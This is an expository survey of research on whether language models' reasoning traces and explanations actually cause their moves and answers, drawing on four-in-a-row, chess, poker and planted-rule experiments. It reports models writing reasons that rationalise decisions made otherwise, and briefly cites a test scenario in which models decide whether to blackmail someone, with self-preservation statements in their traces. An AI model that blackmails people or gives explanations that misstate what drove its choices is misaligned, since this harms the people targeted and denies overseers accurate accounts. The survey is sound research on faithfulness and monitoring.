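A game lets researchers separate the parts of a trace more precisely. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used four-in-a-row, in which two players take turns placing a piece on any empty cell of a board with four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a line wins. Unlike in Connect Four, pieces don't drop to the bottom. Chen and colleagues avoided chess and Go because these games are so common in training data that a model might repeat a good move from it instead of working one out.

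In the study, 27 models played 1,404 games against each other. For 13 of them, the companies release only summaries of the reasoning, which leave out intermediate steps. The analysis therefore covers only the other 14, which produced 9,696 complete reasoning traces.

GPT-5 turned each trace into a tree of the moves that the model explicitly considered. The first level holds the moves the model considered playing, the second holds the replies it considered to each of them, and so on. As a check, a person transcribed 140 traces by hand. GPT-5's tree matched the person's exactly for 75% of them and was typically one move off for the rest. GPT-5 found 97% of the first-level moves and 84% of the fourth-level moves, but it added wrong moves about as often as it missed real ones.

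The trees were shallow, averaging between 1 and 3.5 moves deep depending on the model, counting both sides' moves. An earlier study put human players at 4 to 6 moves, though it inferred this from their play. Language models that considered more first moves won more often, but looking further ahead made no measurable difference once Chen and colleagues accounted for breadth.

### Four formulas for choosing from a tree

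If a model acts on the search in its trace, a formula that does the same should predict its moves. Chen and colleagues compared four formulas, all of which score a position s by

h(s) = w₀ · (m_own − m_opp) + Σ wᵢ · (C_own · nᵢ,own − C_opp · nᵢ,opp)

Here m is higher the closer a player's pieces are to the centre, and the nᵢ count connected pairs, unconnected pairs, threes and fours, leaving out any that the other side has blocked. Fitting the formula to each language model's choices gives the weights w and the value of C for the side to move. C for the other side is 1, so a threat can be worth more or less to the player whose turn it is than to the opponent.

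The formulas differ in the value V that they give to the position after a candidate move:

- The full-tree model uses V(s) = h(s) at the end of each line and works back from there by minimax, as Stockfish does.
- The myopic model uses V(s) = h(s) straight after the candidate move and ignores everything deeper.
- The discount model uses V(s) = (1 − γ) · h(s) + γ · (the minimax value of the next positions). With γ = 0 it is the myopic model, and with γ = 1 it is the full-tree model.
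- The no-tree model uses V(s) = h(s) for every legal move, including moves that the trace never mentions.

The values of the candidates then become probabilities by the same formula that SARFA uses for its shares.

Suppose a trace includes two moves and a reply to each. The position after move A scores 2, but the reply lowers the score to −3. The position after move B scores 1, and the reply lowers it to 0.5.

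| Formula | Value of A | Value of B | Predicted move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-tree | −3 | 0.5 | B (97%) |
| Discount, γ = 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.75 | B (78%) |
| Myopic | 2 | 1 | A (73%) |

A model that acts on what it has just worked out should play B. The language models behaved more like the last row. One of the 14 produced too few usable trees. For each of the other 13, the myopic model predicted moves better than the full-tree model, and the fitted γ was close to zero. When the two formulas disagreed and one of them was right, the myopic model was right on 1,236 turns and the full-tree model on 512. In earlier research on people playing the same game, tree search predicted moves better. But the myopic model also predicted the language models' moves better than the no-tree model, so knowing which moves a trace considered did help to predict the choice.

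Chen and colleagues tested their fitting method by generating artificial choices from each formula, and could identify which formula had produced them for 12 of the 13 models. They also repeated the comparison using a more general scoring function that counts both sides' pieces in every line of four cells. The myopic model still fit better than the full-tree model every time, but γ was no longer close to zero for some of the language models. It was 0.21 and 0.44 for GPT-OSS-120B at high and medium reasoning effort, and 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking. It is probably too strong to say that these models ignore deep search entirely.

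A good fit by the myopic model also doesn't prove that the language model is short-sighted, because the myopic model's score already counts the opponent's open threes. Suppose the language model reasons in its trace that Black will complete a four unless White blocks. The myopic model can predict the block without looking ahead, because every other move leaves the three open and so scores lower. It would therefore fit well even if the reasoning in the trace had caused the block.

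### Removing parts of the trace

Chen and colleagues therefore edited the traces of three of the models. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each paragraph as a description of the board, part of the analysis of one candidate move (a branch), a comparison, a final decision or general commentary. It also recorded which future moves each paragraph mentioned and how far ahead they were. After each edit, the model being tested had to give its move without any new reasoning.

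Removing only the final decision changed the move in at most 2.1% of turns. Every other edit removed the final decision too, so that the model couldn't copy it.

| Edit to the trace | Moves changed, model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the chosen move's branch | 32.0% | 38.8% | 60.2% |
| Then restore its first-step paragraphs | 4.1% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Then restore paragraphs about replies as well | 3.7% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
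| Remove the largest rejected branch instead | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

A first-step paragraph mentions no future moves except the model's own next move. Comparing the first and last rows gives strong evidence that the trace affects the move. If these models had always settled on a move before writing, removing the chosen branch should have made no more difference than removing a rejected one. The trace doesn't affect the move on every turn, though. Two of the models kept their move more than 60% of the time after its whole branch was removed, perhaps because the description of the board already suggested it.

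The second row suggests that the deep calculation in the trace mostly doesn't affect which move the model chooses. When only the first-step paragraphs were put back in the branch, all three models kept their move more than 95% of the time. If a model explained a move by saying, "They have to block here, and then I get two threats at once", that calculation could be correct about the game and still have been unnecessary for choosing the move.

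### Where the deep calculation could still matter

A first-step paragraph may already contain the result of the deeper analysis. Suppose a branch opens with "What about (1,4)?", spends three paragraphs on replies, and closes with "So (1,4) looks strong." The closing paragraph names only the model's own next move, so it goes back in with the first-step text. The three middle paragraphs may have produced that verdict, but deleting them makes no difference because the verdict is still in the text.

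Testing this would require deleting the deep paragraphs and every verdict that follows them, then letting the model write new verdicts. Chen and colleagues didn't let the model write new reasoning, so their result shows only that the model no longer needs the deep text once the shallow text is there. They also don't report the reverse edit, which removes the shallow paragraphs and keeps the deep ones. If that also preserved the move, each kind of text could make up for the loss of the other, as the two white rooks can in Spinnato's chess position.

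The third row of the table is less informative than it looks, because the paragraphs restored there mention only the opponent's replies. Paragraphs that mention both sides' moves, such as "If I play (1,4) and they block at (1,5)", are still left out, as are any that look further ahead. Most of the evidence against deep calculation is therefore in the second row.

The numbers in the first row may be large because removing the chosen branch also removes every comparison that mentions the chosen move, leaving a trace that mostly discusses other moves. A model that has to answer immediately may pick one of those simply because the trace mentions it. Leaving in one neutral sentence that names the chosen move would show how much of the effect comes from removing the reasons for the move and how much from removing its mention.

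Edited traces are also unlike anything the model would write. Macar and colleagues measured how much this matters in a test scenario where models decide whether to blackmail someone. Inserting sentences that the researchers wrote or took from other traces barely changed the decisions. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model generated at that point had much larger effects. Models also tend to bring back a deleted idea, so the researchers kept regenerating the text until the idea no longer came back. They then found that statements about self-preservation, which look like an explanation of the blackmail, had almost no effect on it, while sentences that formed a plan had a larger effect.

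In four-in-a-row, the effect of removing the chosen branch can't come entirely from the edited text being strange, because removing a rejected branch also leaves a gap and changed almost nothing. But artificial edits tend to make a real influence look smaller, so the deep paragraphs could have some effect that the edits didn't show.

The result also comes from a single game, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. That game's board has 36 cells, so most threats are visible without calculation. In chess, a sacrifice looks bad until one sees the moves that follow, and a model that never based its choice on those moves would rarely sacrifice. The experiment is worth repeating on chess positions that call for a sacrifice.

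### How training affects the match

A simpler failure is when the trace supports one move and the model plays another. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* reports that whether this happens depends partly on training. In the study, Qwen2.5 7B-Instruct, a small language model, was trained to play chess in two stages, starting with learning from examples. "Best Move" examples give a position and the engine's top move, with no reasoning. "Best Line" examples give the next four to six moves of best play for both sides and how much the evaluation changes. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model wrote a trace and an answer, and the reward depended on the answer.

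After reinforcement learning, the Best Move model often gave a sensible move that had little to do with its trace. The Best Line model mostly kept the two consistent. The study's overall score for reasoning, out of 10, averages this consistency with two other qualities:

| First-stage training | Reasoning score before reinforcement learning | After | Move quality after (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
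| Best Move | 5.7 | 2.2 | 0.82 |
| Best Line | 5.7 | 5.3 | 0.75 |
| Best Move, then Best Line | 5.8 | 5.3 | 0.83 |

All three runs also included smaller amounts of other chess data. The third model played best and kept its score, so a model can play well without losing coherent reasoning. But Best Line examples don't guarantee coherent reasoning. In runs with a quarter as much first-stage data, the Best Line model's score also fell, from 5.6 to 3.5.

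The study suggests that the Best Move model had learned to choose moves without any text and was rationalising a move it had "already decided". This is plausible, but the study checked the traces by having another language model, gpt-oss-120b, judge whether each one fitted the answer, not by editing them. The judge's consistency ratings correlated at 0.68 with one researcher's, which is reasonable but far from perfect. A clear mismatch is good evidence that the trace's conclusion didn't decide the move, but a match is much weaker evidence that it did, because a good rationalisation would match too. Tests that mask the move and have a reader infer it from the explanation have the same limitation. The next step would be to give both models a trace that argues for a different move and see which follows it. The study also used only one base model, so other models may respond differently to the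 same examples.

An apparent mismatch between a model's reasoning and its action can also come from how researchers extract the decision from the reasoning. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had language models play poker and compared their stated decisions with their actions. A program that searched for phrases such as "should raise" found a mismatch in 26.4% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, but it had often recorded an option mentioned in passing as the model's decision. When the model had to state its decision on a separate line, the mismatch rate was 0.7%.

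Wang found a more serious gap between the reasoning and the stated decision. In one hand, Haiku estimated its chance of winning at 42% and the chance it needed to break even at 16.7%. It correctly stated a rule to raise if its chance of winning was more than five percentage points above the break-even chance, but then called because of the hand's "marginal strength". Such cases made up a third of the errors Wang could classify, and 99.5% of them were too cautious. Poor arithmetic would have produced errors in both directions, so something other than the stated rule was influencing the decision. The share of such cases was only 8% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) reports a similar gap in a task where a model repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. The model correctly worked out which option to try in 89% of its rationales, but it often chose another.

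When Wang told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically and leave out qualitative caveats, it broke its own rule in 6.8% of decisions instead of 13.9%. Wang takes this as evidence that hedging language overrides the rule. But the instruction also told the model that it must raise whenever the rule required it, which could have reduced the errors whether or not the hedging had caused them.

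## Whether a language model's explanation fits the move it chose

Testers need the whole reasoning trace to edit it, but companies often release only a summary or a finished explanation. Testers can still check whether the explanation fits the chosen move in particular. Stock comments would fail this check because they fit most sensible moves.

The recoverability test measures how well an explanation fits the move the model chose. The tester hides every mention of the move, gives the rest of the explanation and the position to another language model, and asks it to name the move. Parfenova calls the second model the decoder and defines recoverability as the share of explanations from which the decoder names the chosen move.

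A model might give the explanation "I moved the rook to stop the knight reaching e5". With the move hidden, the decoder is told only that the move stopped the knight from reaching a good square. A capable decoder will pick the rook move if it is the only sensible way to do that. But if pushing a pawn to f4 would also work, the decoder may pick the wrong move even though the explanation is true.

### Why the test needs controls

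A decoder can identify the move without using the reasons, because the position may have one obvious move or the explanation may give the move away despite the masking. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) dealt with both problems in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, for explanations of answers to commonsense and logic questions. They estimated that even explanations written by people gave away the answer about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in the other.

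Their measure starts from the gain, which is the decoder's accuracy with the explanation minus its accuracy with the question alone. An explanation counts as leaking if the decoder can name the answer from it without seeing the question. The score is then

½ · (average gain for leaking explanations) + ½ · (average gain for the others)

so the leaking explanations can't dominate the result just because there are more of them.

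In chess, a position-only control, in which the decoder gets no explanation, shows how often it would guess the move anyway. An explanation taken from another puzzle shows whether chess-sounding text helps by itself. An unmasked explanation shows whether the decoder can do the task when the text contains the answer. If it can't, its failures on masked text are weak evidence about the explanations.

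### Two hundred endgames

Parfenova used 200 Lichess endgame puzzles rated 500 to 2000. GPT-4.1-mini chose a move in each puzzle and explained it under three prompts: one for a brief explanation, one for a calculation and one for a lesson. Three decoders then predicted the move from the masked explanations. The ranges below cover the three prompts.

| Decoder | Named GPT-4.1-mini's move | Named the puzzle's solution |
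|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 38–40% | 6–9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7–8% | 0.5–2.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 6–10% | 1–2% |

The gap between the two columns is mostly due to GPT-4.1-mini's poor play. It found the solution in only 7% to 9.5% of puzzles, and under the calculation prompt fewer than half of its answers were legal moves. An explanation of a wrong move should lead the decoder to that move, so the low figures for the solution don't indicate a fault in the explanations.

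The 38–40% is harder to interpret, because GPT-4.1-mini was decoding its own explanations. Shown the same position again, it may simply have preferred the same move again. A position-only control would measure this, but Parfenova ran the controls with only the other two decoders. They cover 50 of the puzzles, with the three prompts pooled:

| What the decoder saw | Llama named the model's move | Qwen named it |
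|---|---|---|
| Position only | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Position and masked explanation | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| Position and more heavily masked explanation | 7.3% | 2.7% |
| Position and unrelated explanation | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Explanation without the position | 0% | 0% |
| Position and unmasked explanation | 68.0% | 73.7% |

For Llama, the masked explanation added about four correct guesses in 150, which could easily be chance. The last row shows that both decoders could usually name the move when the text revealed it.

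Both decoders often failed to name any move, which counted as a wrong answer. Llama gave a usable answer to only 44% of the masked explanations for these 50 puzzles, though it had answered almost all of them in the full set of 200. Among its usable answers, the success rate was 9% with the position alone and 17% with the masked explanation. The explanations may contain a little information about the move, but 50 puzzles are too few to establish this.

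The masking is also imperfect. In an audit of 60 explanations, the standard mask left words about promotion in 57% of them. If a pawn is one step from the last rank, "promote the pawn" almost names the move, but it may also be the real reason for the move. The heavier mask removes such words, but it also removes some legitimate reasons.

### Unrelated explanations make a difference

Parfenova also had another model, Qwen2.5-32B, rank every legal move in each of the 50 puzzles by how likely it was to write that move next. Under the brief prompt, the solution was among its top three moves in 42% of puzzles when it was given only the position, and in 26% when it was also given an explanation from a different puzzle. Adding such an explanation lowered the share from 40% to 22% under the calculation prompt. The drop under the teaching prompt, from 36% to 30%, was too small to count as evidence.

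Irrelevant text can push a model away from the right move. If chess text from the wrong position does this, unrelated explanations are a fairer baseline than no text for checking whether an explanation contains anything about the position. Compared with no text, the heavily masked explanations barely changed how often the solution was in the top three (by −6, +2 and 0 percentage points). Compared with unrelated explanations, they increased it by 10, 20 and 6 points, so they look somewhat better against the fairer baseline.

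Chess vocabulary can make an explanation more specific without making the move better. In rook endings, the decoder named GPT-4.1-mini's move 52% of the time when the model mentioned a rook-ending theme, compared with 40% when it didn't. But the move was correct in 9% of cases with such a theme, compared with 14% of cases without one.

### Fitting the move and causing it

A high recoverability score shows that an explanation singles out the chosen move, but not that the stated reasons produced the choice, because a good rationalisation would also score well. A faithful explanation can also score badly. For example, "I put rooks on open files whenever I can" might be why the program moved, but the decoder could still have to choose between two rooks.

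Predicting what the model will do in a different case is a more demanding test. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models for decisions about patients, employees and moral dilemmas, along with explanations. Other models then predicted each model's decision in a similar case, with and without its explanation. The score is

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

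which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. It ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had made the same decision. But between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the new case wrong.

Moving the knight to b6 in the rook example tests the same kind of prediction, and an explanation that fits the original move perfectly can still fail this test. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for language models in general. They found that many explanations of a model's behaviour were compelling but probably incomplete or partly wrong, so they used only the measured effects of edits as ground truth.

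GPT-4.1-mini is too weak at chess for its explanations to matter much to a player, so the test is more interesting for a model that plays well.

### How QUEEN works

Bhaskar and colleagues built QUEEN by connecting the layers of two existing networks. One is a Leela network with 240 million parameters, used without search, and the other is SmolLM3-3B, a small general-purpose language model. The connections let the language model use Leela's activity as it writes each word.

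They trained it in three stages:

1. They froze both networks and trained the connections on questions with computer-generated answers, such as which pieces stand on the g-file or what captures are available. Later questions asked about positions up to eight moves ahead. The finished connections gave at least 96% correct answers on every type of question.
2. GPT-5.6-Sol wrote analyses of 15,000 positions. After discarding those with illegal or bad moves, the researchers trained the combined model on about 8,600.
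3. Over seven rounds, the model then learned from merged analyses of the positions after its three most promising moves. Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, did the merging. The researchers kept a merged explanation only if its principal variation was better than the one the model had given before, and trained the next version on what they kept.

The merging step affects faithfulness because Qwen had to recommend the move whose resulting position had the lowest evaluation for the opponent, even if the written analysis seemed to favour another. These evaluations therefore determined the move. The model had produced them after writing its own analyses, so the reasons in those analyses may have influenced the evaluations. But QUEEN learned to imitate explanations that Qwen wrote to support a move already chosen.

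QUEEN's estimated rating rose from 1782 to 2697 over the seven rounds. Each estimate comes from 32 games against eight engines, and the rating fell from 2539 to 2434 in one round, so an error of 100 points would not be surprising. An error of that size is far too small to explain QUEEN's lead of almost 500 points over Gemini-3.1-Pro.

Most of this strength depends on Leela. When Bhaskar and colleagues replaced the network with a written list of the pieces and stopped after the second stage, the share of tactical puzzles with no mistake on the first move fell from 73.9% to 9.7%. They didn't report how well QUEEN plays if it names a move without writing an explanation, which would show how much the explanation helps.

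S I, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent*, give a reason to expect that some of what determines the move will be missing from the written explanation. They trained two versions of a similar system. Both received a text summary of Leela's preferred moves and evaluations, and one also received Leela's internal activity. The version with the internal activity did better throughout training, and they call the gap a "verbalization debt". If Leela's activity contains useful information that the summary leaves out, QUEEN can use it to choose a move without putting it into words.

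### Scoring QUEEN's explanations

The accuracy of the variations is the most objective part of the evaluation. Bhaskar and colleagues had Stockfish check every move in each principal variation and counted a move as a mistake if it lowered the player's expected win rate by at least 10 percentage points.

| | First move sound, tactical | Whole variation sound, tactical | First move sound, general | Whole variation sound, general |
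|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 91.6% | 68.8% | 97.1% | 66.6% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 82.5% | 66.9% | 89.0% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 81.9% | 65.1% | 86.8% | 61.5% |

QUEEN is best in every column, but its lead shrinks from about 9 points on the first move to about 2 on the whole tactical variation, because its variations more often go wrong after a sound first move. Dividing the whole-variation score by the first-move score gives the share of sound first moves that were followed by a sound variation, which is 75% for QUEEN, 81% for Gemini and 79% for Sol. This doesn't prove that QUEEN calculates worse, since it probably found sound first moves in harder puzzles and its variations may be longer. But it does suggest that QUEEN is better at choosing a move than at showing what follows from it.

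GPT-5.6-Sol graded the prose and had access to Stockfish's three best lines. It gave both QUEEN and itself 3.51 out of 5 for the moves and variations discussed. For chess concepts, it gave QUEEN 2.76, Gemini 3.30 and itself 3.61. Under the grading instructions, a 3 means the analysis is generally right but has serious errors about themes and patterns, and a 2 means such errors make up most of the analysis.

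In one printed example of these errors, QUEEN writes that a black knight on f8 "is still on its starting square". Black's knights start on b8 and g8, so this one must have moved at least twice. Anyone who knows the rules can see that the claim is false, but neither the rating nor the principal variation would reveal it.

A model may grade its own work too leniently. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested model judges on criteria that a program could verify. When an output failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to pass it by mistake if they had written it. The effect was far larger for GPT-5 on programming problems. The grading of QUEEN was also not blind, because the instructions warned Sol about the unusual symbols that some analyses use for pieces and squares.

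Still, self-preference can't explain the whole gap, since Sol also rated Gemini's use of concepts above QUEEN's. A second judge from another company would give a better estimate of the gap's size. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that invented themes survive the merging step and pass from one round to the next.

### Whether QUEEN copies Leela

QUEEN could have learned the shortcut of reading Leela's top move from Leela's activity and then writing reasons for it. Bhaskar and colleagues looked for this in 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, where copying should be easiest to distinguish from independent choice. QUEEN chose Leela's top move in 46.2% of them, another of Leela's top five in 39.1%, and a move outside the top five in 14.7%.

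That rules out copying on every move. But a random choice among five equal moves would match Leela's only 20% of the time, and QUEEN matched it 46.2% of the time. Two strong players often agree without copying, so the higher rate doesn't show partial copying. It would help to know how often Stockfish agrees with Leela in the same positions.

The disagreement doesn't show whether QUEEN's written analysis led it to a different move or only justified a move it chose for other reasons. Some of the disagreement could also be noise if QUEEN reads Leela's preferences imperfectly.

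Bhaskar and colleagues trained a second version of QUEEN in the same way, but replaced Sol's initial analyses with ones that a program had assembled from Stockfish's older, handwritten evaluation features. In a position they print for both versions, both recommend moving the queen to c2. The original version's explanation is that this helps connect the rooks, and that version's next move puts a rook on the d-file. One reason in the second version's explanation is that the queen move avoids committing the rook to the d-file too early. Each explanation could be faithful to its own model. But if the reasons change with the training text and the move doesn't, the move may come from something the two versions share, such as the Leela network. One position is very little evidence, but the comparison would be easy to repeat on a thousand.

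### An experiment that would decide it

QUEEN writes its analysis first, then names its move in a separate field, so a tester can change the analysis before QUEEN names the move.

The tester would begin with two nearly equal moves, A and B, and have QUEEN write an analysis in favour of each. The tester would then remove every statement of which move is best, because small models tend to copy an answer from the text. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, tested a 3-billion-parameter model, which is about the size of QUEEN's language model. Corrupting the last third of worked solutions to arithmetic problems lowered the model's accuracy by 76 percentage points. After Garcia removed the line that stated the answer, the same kind of corruption lowered it by only 4 points.

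A tester would then give QUEEN the original position twice, once with the reasons for A and once with the reasons for B, and record its move each time. If its preference shifts toward the move that the reasons support, the text helps to cause its choice. Reworded analyses and analyses of other positions would serve as controls, because unrelated explanations also shifted preferences in Parfenova's experiments.

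An explanation may still be faithful even if swapping the reasons changes nothing, as Lanham and colleagues noted about reasoning written after the answer is settled. The second half of the experiment therefore changes the board so that the stated reason no longer holds, makes a control edit of similar size, and lets QUEEN start over.

| Swapping the written reasons changes the move | Removing the stated reason from the board changes the move | Most likely reading |
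|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The reason is real, and the prose helps to turn it into a move |
| No | Yes | QUEEN settled on the move first, and the prose reports a real reason |
| Yes | No | The prose influences the move, but QUEEN would have found other reasons for it |
| No | No | The prose is a rationalisation, unless a second reason was enough by itself |

A probe that looks for the move before QUEEN starts writing might be able to replace the first half. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, a 2026 paper, uses such probes on yes-or-no questions.

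*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* compares the model's average activity before "yes" answers with its average before "no" answers, and tests whether the difference predicts new answers. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied decisions about whether to use a software tool. They could often predict the decision from the model's activity before the reasoning began. When they shifted this activity toward the opposite decision, the decision changed in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. The written reasoning then often justified the new decision.

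In QUEEN, though, a probe could succeed simply because Leela's activity already contains Leela's preferences, whether or not the language model has acted on them. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) also warns that a probe can pick up the option a model is about to mention instead of the one it will finally choose.

QUEEN's design allows a more precise test. The tester could let QUEEN write its analysis with the knight on d7, then supply Leela's activity from the position with the knight on b6 only while QUEEN names the move. If the move changes even though the written analysis still has the knight on d7, QUEEN is taking the move at least partly from Leela and not from its own analysis. The mismatch itself might disrupt the model, so this test also needs the control edit with the knight on c6.

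In *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024) used activation patching to measure how much each part of a model's activity affected its answer and how much it affected its explanation, then scored how similar the two patterns were. For QUEEN, a low score would be a warning sign, but a high score would be weaker evidence of faithfulness, because a model that makes up its reasons may still rely on the same squares to choose the move and to justify it.

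### Why good scores don't add up to faithfulness

Suppose Stockfish chooses a move and a principal variation, and a good language model then writes a commentary on them. This system would play far better than QUEEN. Its variations would contain almost no mistakes, and with some care the commentary could be fluent and use chess concepts correctly. It would beat QUEEN on all three qualities that Bhaskar and colleagues measure. But the commentary could not have influenced the move, because Stockfish chose the move before the language model wrote anything.

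## Training a model on a known rule and asking for its reasons

The cause of a language model's decision is normally hidden, but experimenters can create a known cause through training. They pick a rule and train the model on answers that follow it, without ever stating the rule. Once the model's answers to new questions also follow the rule, they ask the model for its reasons and compare these with the rule. The rule is the closest available thing to ground truth about what caused the decision.

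Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, tried this with simple rules for classifying text. GPT-3 completely failed to state seven of the ten rules in their test, even after further training on correct explanations. GPT-4 did much better.

### Three numbers to check

Ryd (2026), in *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, designed a lookup task whose correct explanation has parts that a tester can mark separately. The prompt contains two tables, the first giving a number for each of several Greek letters and the second giving a colour for each number. The model gets two letters and has to name a colour.

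Suppose the first table has β = 14 and λ = 9, and the second has 5 = green, 9 = blue, 14 = red and 23 = yellow. For β and λ, the right answer is green, because 14 − 9 = 5. The instructions never mention subtraction, so the model has to learn it from examples. Both tables change with every example, so the model can't memorise which letters go with which colours.

A full explanation has to include the two numbers, 14 and 9, and their difference, 5. If the model writes that it added the numbers, the explanation is false, because a sum of 23 would have made the answer yellow. If it writes that it used only the first letter's number, that is also false, because the answer would have been red. The explanation could also be incomplete, giving the two numbers correctly but leaving out the subtraction.

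Ryd used three other tasks:

- In the sorting task, the model puts four to eight different whole numbers between 1 and 100 in increasing order.
- Hot Square Capture is a game that Ryd made up, with one piece per player on a four-by-four board. Pieces move one square up, down or sideways. A player wins by capturing the other piece, but can do so only from a "hot" square. The hot squares form a checkerboard pattern that includes both starting corners.
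- In the chess task, the model gives the first move of the solution to a Lichess puzzle.

Ryd trained two models, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b, to answer without writing any reasoning first. Ryd then asked them to justify an answer they had just given and, in a separate conversation, to explain the rules of the task. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the rules, graded both responses. Chess was the one task without a planted rule, and for it Ryd asked only for the justification. Ryd knew the winning moves but not what led the models to them, so the chess grades mainly measure whether the model's claim about the game is correct.

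### Invented reasons

Both models got better at all four tasks. On chess and Hot Square Capture, their explanations didn't improve with their answers, and they typically made up reasons. One wrote that a move is valid if the square between the two pieces is hot, which is not a rule of the game. Ryd concludes that the models couldn't give correct reasons for their answers, with sorting as a partial exception. They could usually state the sorting rule and justify the result, but a model can easily work out a justification afterwards from the sorted list.

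Ryd also trained both models on Hot Square Capture by reinforcement learning and let them reason in writing before each move. They learned to play, but what they wrote about the rules was incoherent or illegible. When Ryd asked for the rules after training, Llama gave wrong ones, and gpt-oss-20b still answered that it didn't know them. This resembles the chess model trained on best moves alone, whose reasoning didn't match its answers. Rewarding only the final move does not directly encourage a correct description of the game.

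### Guessing the rule

In another version of the lookup task, the model had to add the two numbers instead of subtracting them. The trained model often stated this rule correctly, but when Ryd asked the original model, before this training, the same question, it guessed addition about as often.

Any planted-rule experiment needs this guessing control. Suppose a trained model names the rule in 40% of conversations. If the untrained model names it in 5%, the training has given the model something to report. If the untrained model names it in 38%, the correct answers are no evidence of self-knowledge, though they don't rule it out, because a lucky guess and an accurate report look the same. Planting a rule that the model is unlikely to guess solves this problem. Increasing order is a poor choice because it is probably the first sorting rule anyone would suggest.

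*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) found the same weakness in a different type of test. Earlier researchers had calculated labels from a model's internal activity and taken the model's success at predicting them as a sign that it could observe that activity. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers that saw only the input text, and these predicted the labels at least as well as the models did. The models could therefore have worked out the labels from the text.

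### Different rules with the same answers

A model may also solve the task by a method other than the planted rule, in which case an explanation that looks wrong could be right. Ryd's example of an unreliable explanation of the sorting task is that the model sorted the numbers by string length and then alphabetically. This method puts whole numbers from 1 to 100 in the right order, with one-digit numbers first, then 10 to 99, then 100, so no list in the task could prove the explanation false. A language model receives numbers as text, so it could conceivably sort them this way.

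Hot Square Capture has a similar problem. Every move is from a hot square to a cold one or the reverse, so "you can capture only from a hot square" and "you can capture only a piece on a cold square" are the same rule. A judge who has only the first version might mark the second as a mistake. A model could also play well with only a partial understanding of the capture rule, because 86% of the game's 480 positions are draws with best play, and several moves may keep the draw.

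The lookup task is safer, because another method would have to give the same colour for every new pair of random tables. But correct colours don't show which steps the network used, and Ryd acknowledges that the assumed steps could be wrong. Activation patching could test them. If the assumed steps are right, replacing the activity that seems to represent 5 with activity from a prompt where the difference is 8 should make the model name the colour for 8.

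### Reporting planted preferences

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, had much more success with planted preferences. They invented 100 choosers, each with one type of choice to make, such as Macbeth buying a flat. The options always differed in the same five attributes, and each chooser had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. The chooser picks the option with the higher total of

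w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

where the w's are the weights and the x's are the option's attributes, converted to a common scale. If Macbeth's weight is −60 for floor area and 80 for ceiling height, and the other three attributes are equal, a flat with values of 0.9 and 0.2 scores −38 on these two. One with values of 0.3 and 0.6 scores 30, so Macbeth takes the smaller flat with the higher ceilings.

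Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character. The weights never appeared in the training data. They then had the models make 50 new choices per character and used those choices to estimate the weights the models were using. In separate conversations, they asked the models to report their weights. They compared the reports with the estimated weights, so a model that had learned slightly different weights from the planted ones could still score well.

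The table shows the correlation between reported and actual weights, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses by the model before any training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports after learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports after further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row is the guessing control, and it shows that luck can explain little of the results. A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights, so they are informative but far from complete. For the last row, the models were trained to report on half of the characters and tested on the other half.

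The extra training also helped with choices for new characters, where the models relied on preferences they already had. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because a model's ordinary preferences are much easier to guess than random ones. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) describes a case in which a model's reports about itself improved after training, but so did predictions based on the average behaviour of a group of models, because the training had simply made the model more typical.

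### Why some models can report and others can't

The two studies' results may differ partly because of the questions they asked. Plunkett and colleagues named the five attributes and asked for a number for each, so a model could be partly right. Ryd asked the model to describe a procedure with several steps in its own words. A reader commenting on Ryd's study suggested another reason, which is that a model can easily describe itself as a cautious chooser but can hardly describe itself as someone who converts symbols into numbers and subtracts them.

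The format can't be the whole explanation, though, because smaller models also misreport their weights on the preference task. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the task with five Qwen3 models. All five learned to make the right choices, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, began to report the planted weights accurately. The weights reported by the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter models tended to be the opposite of their actual weights, and Atkinson and colleagues can't explain why.

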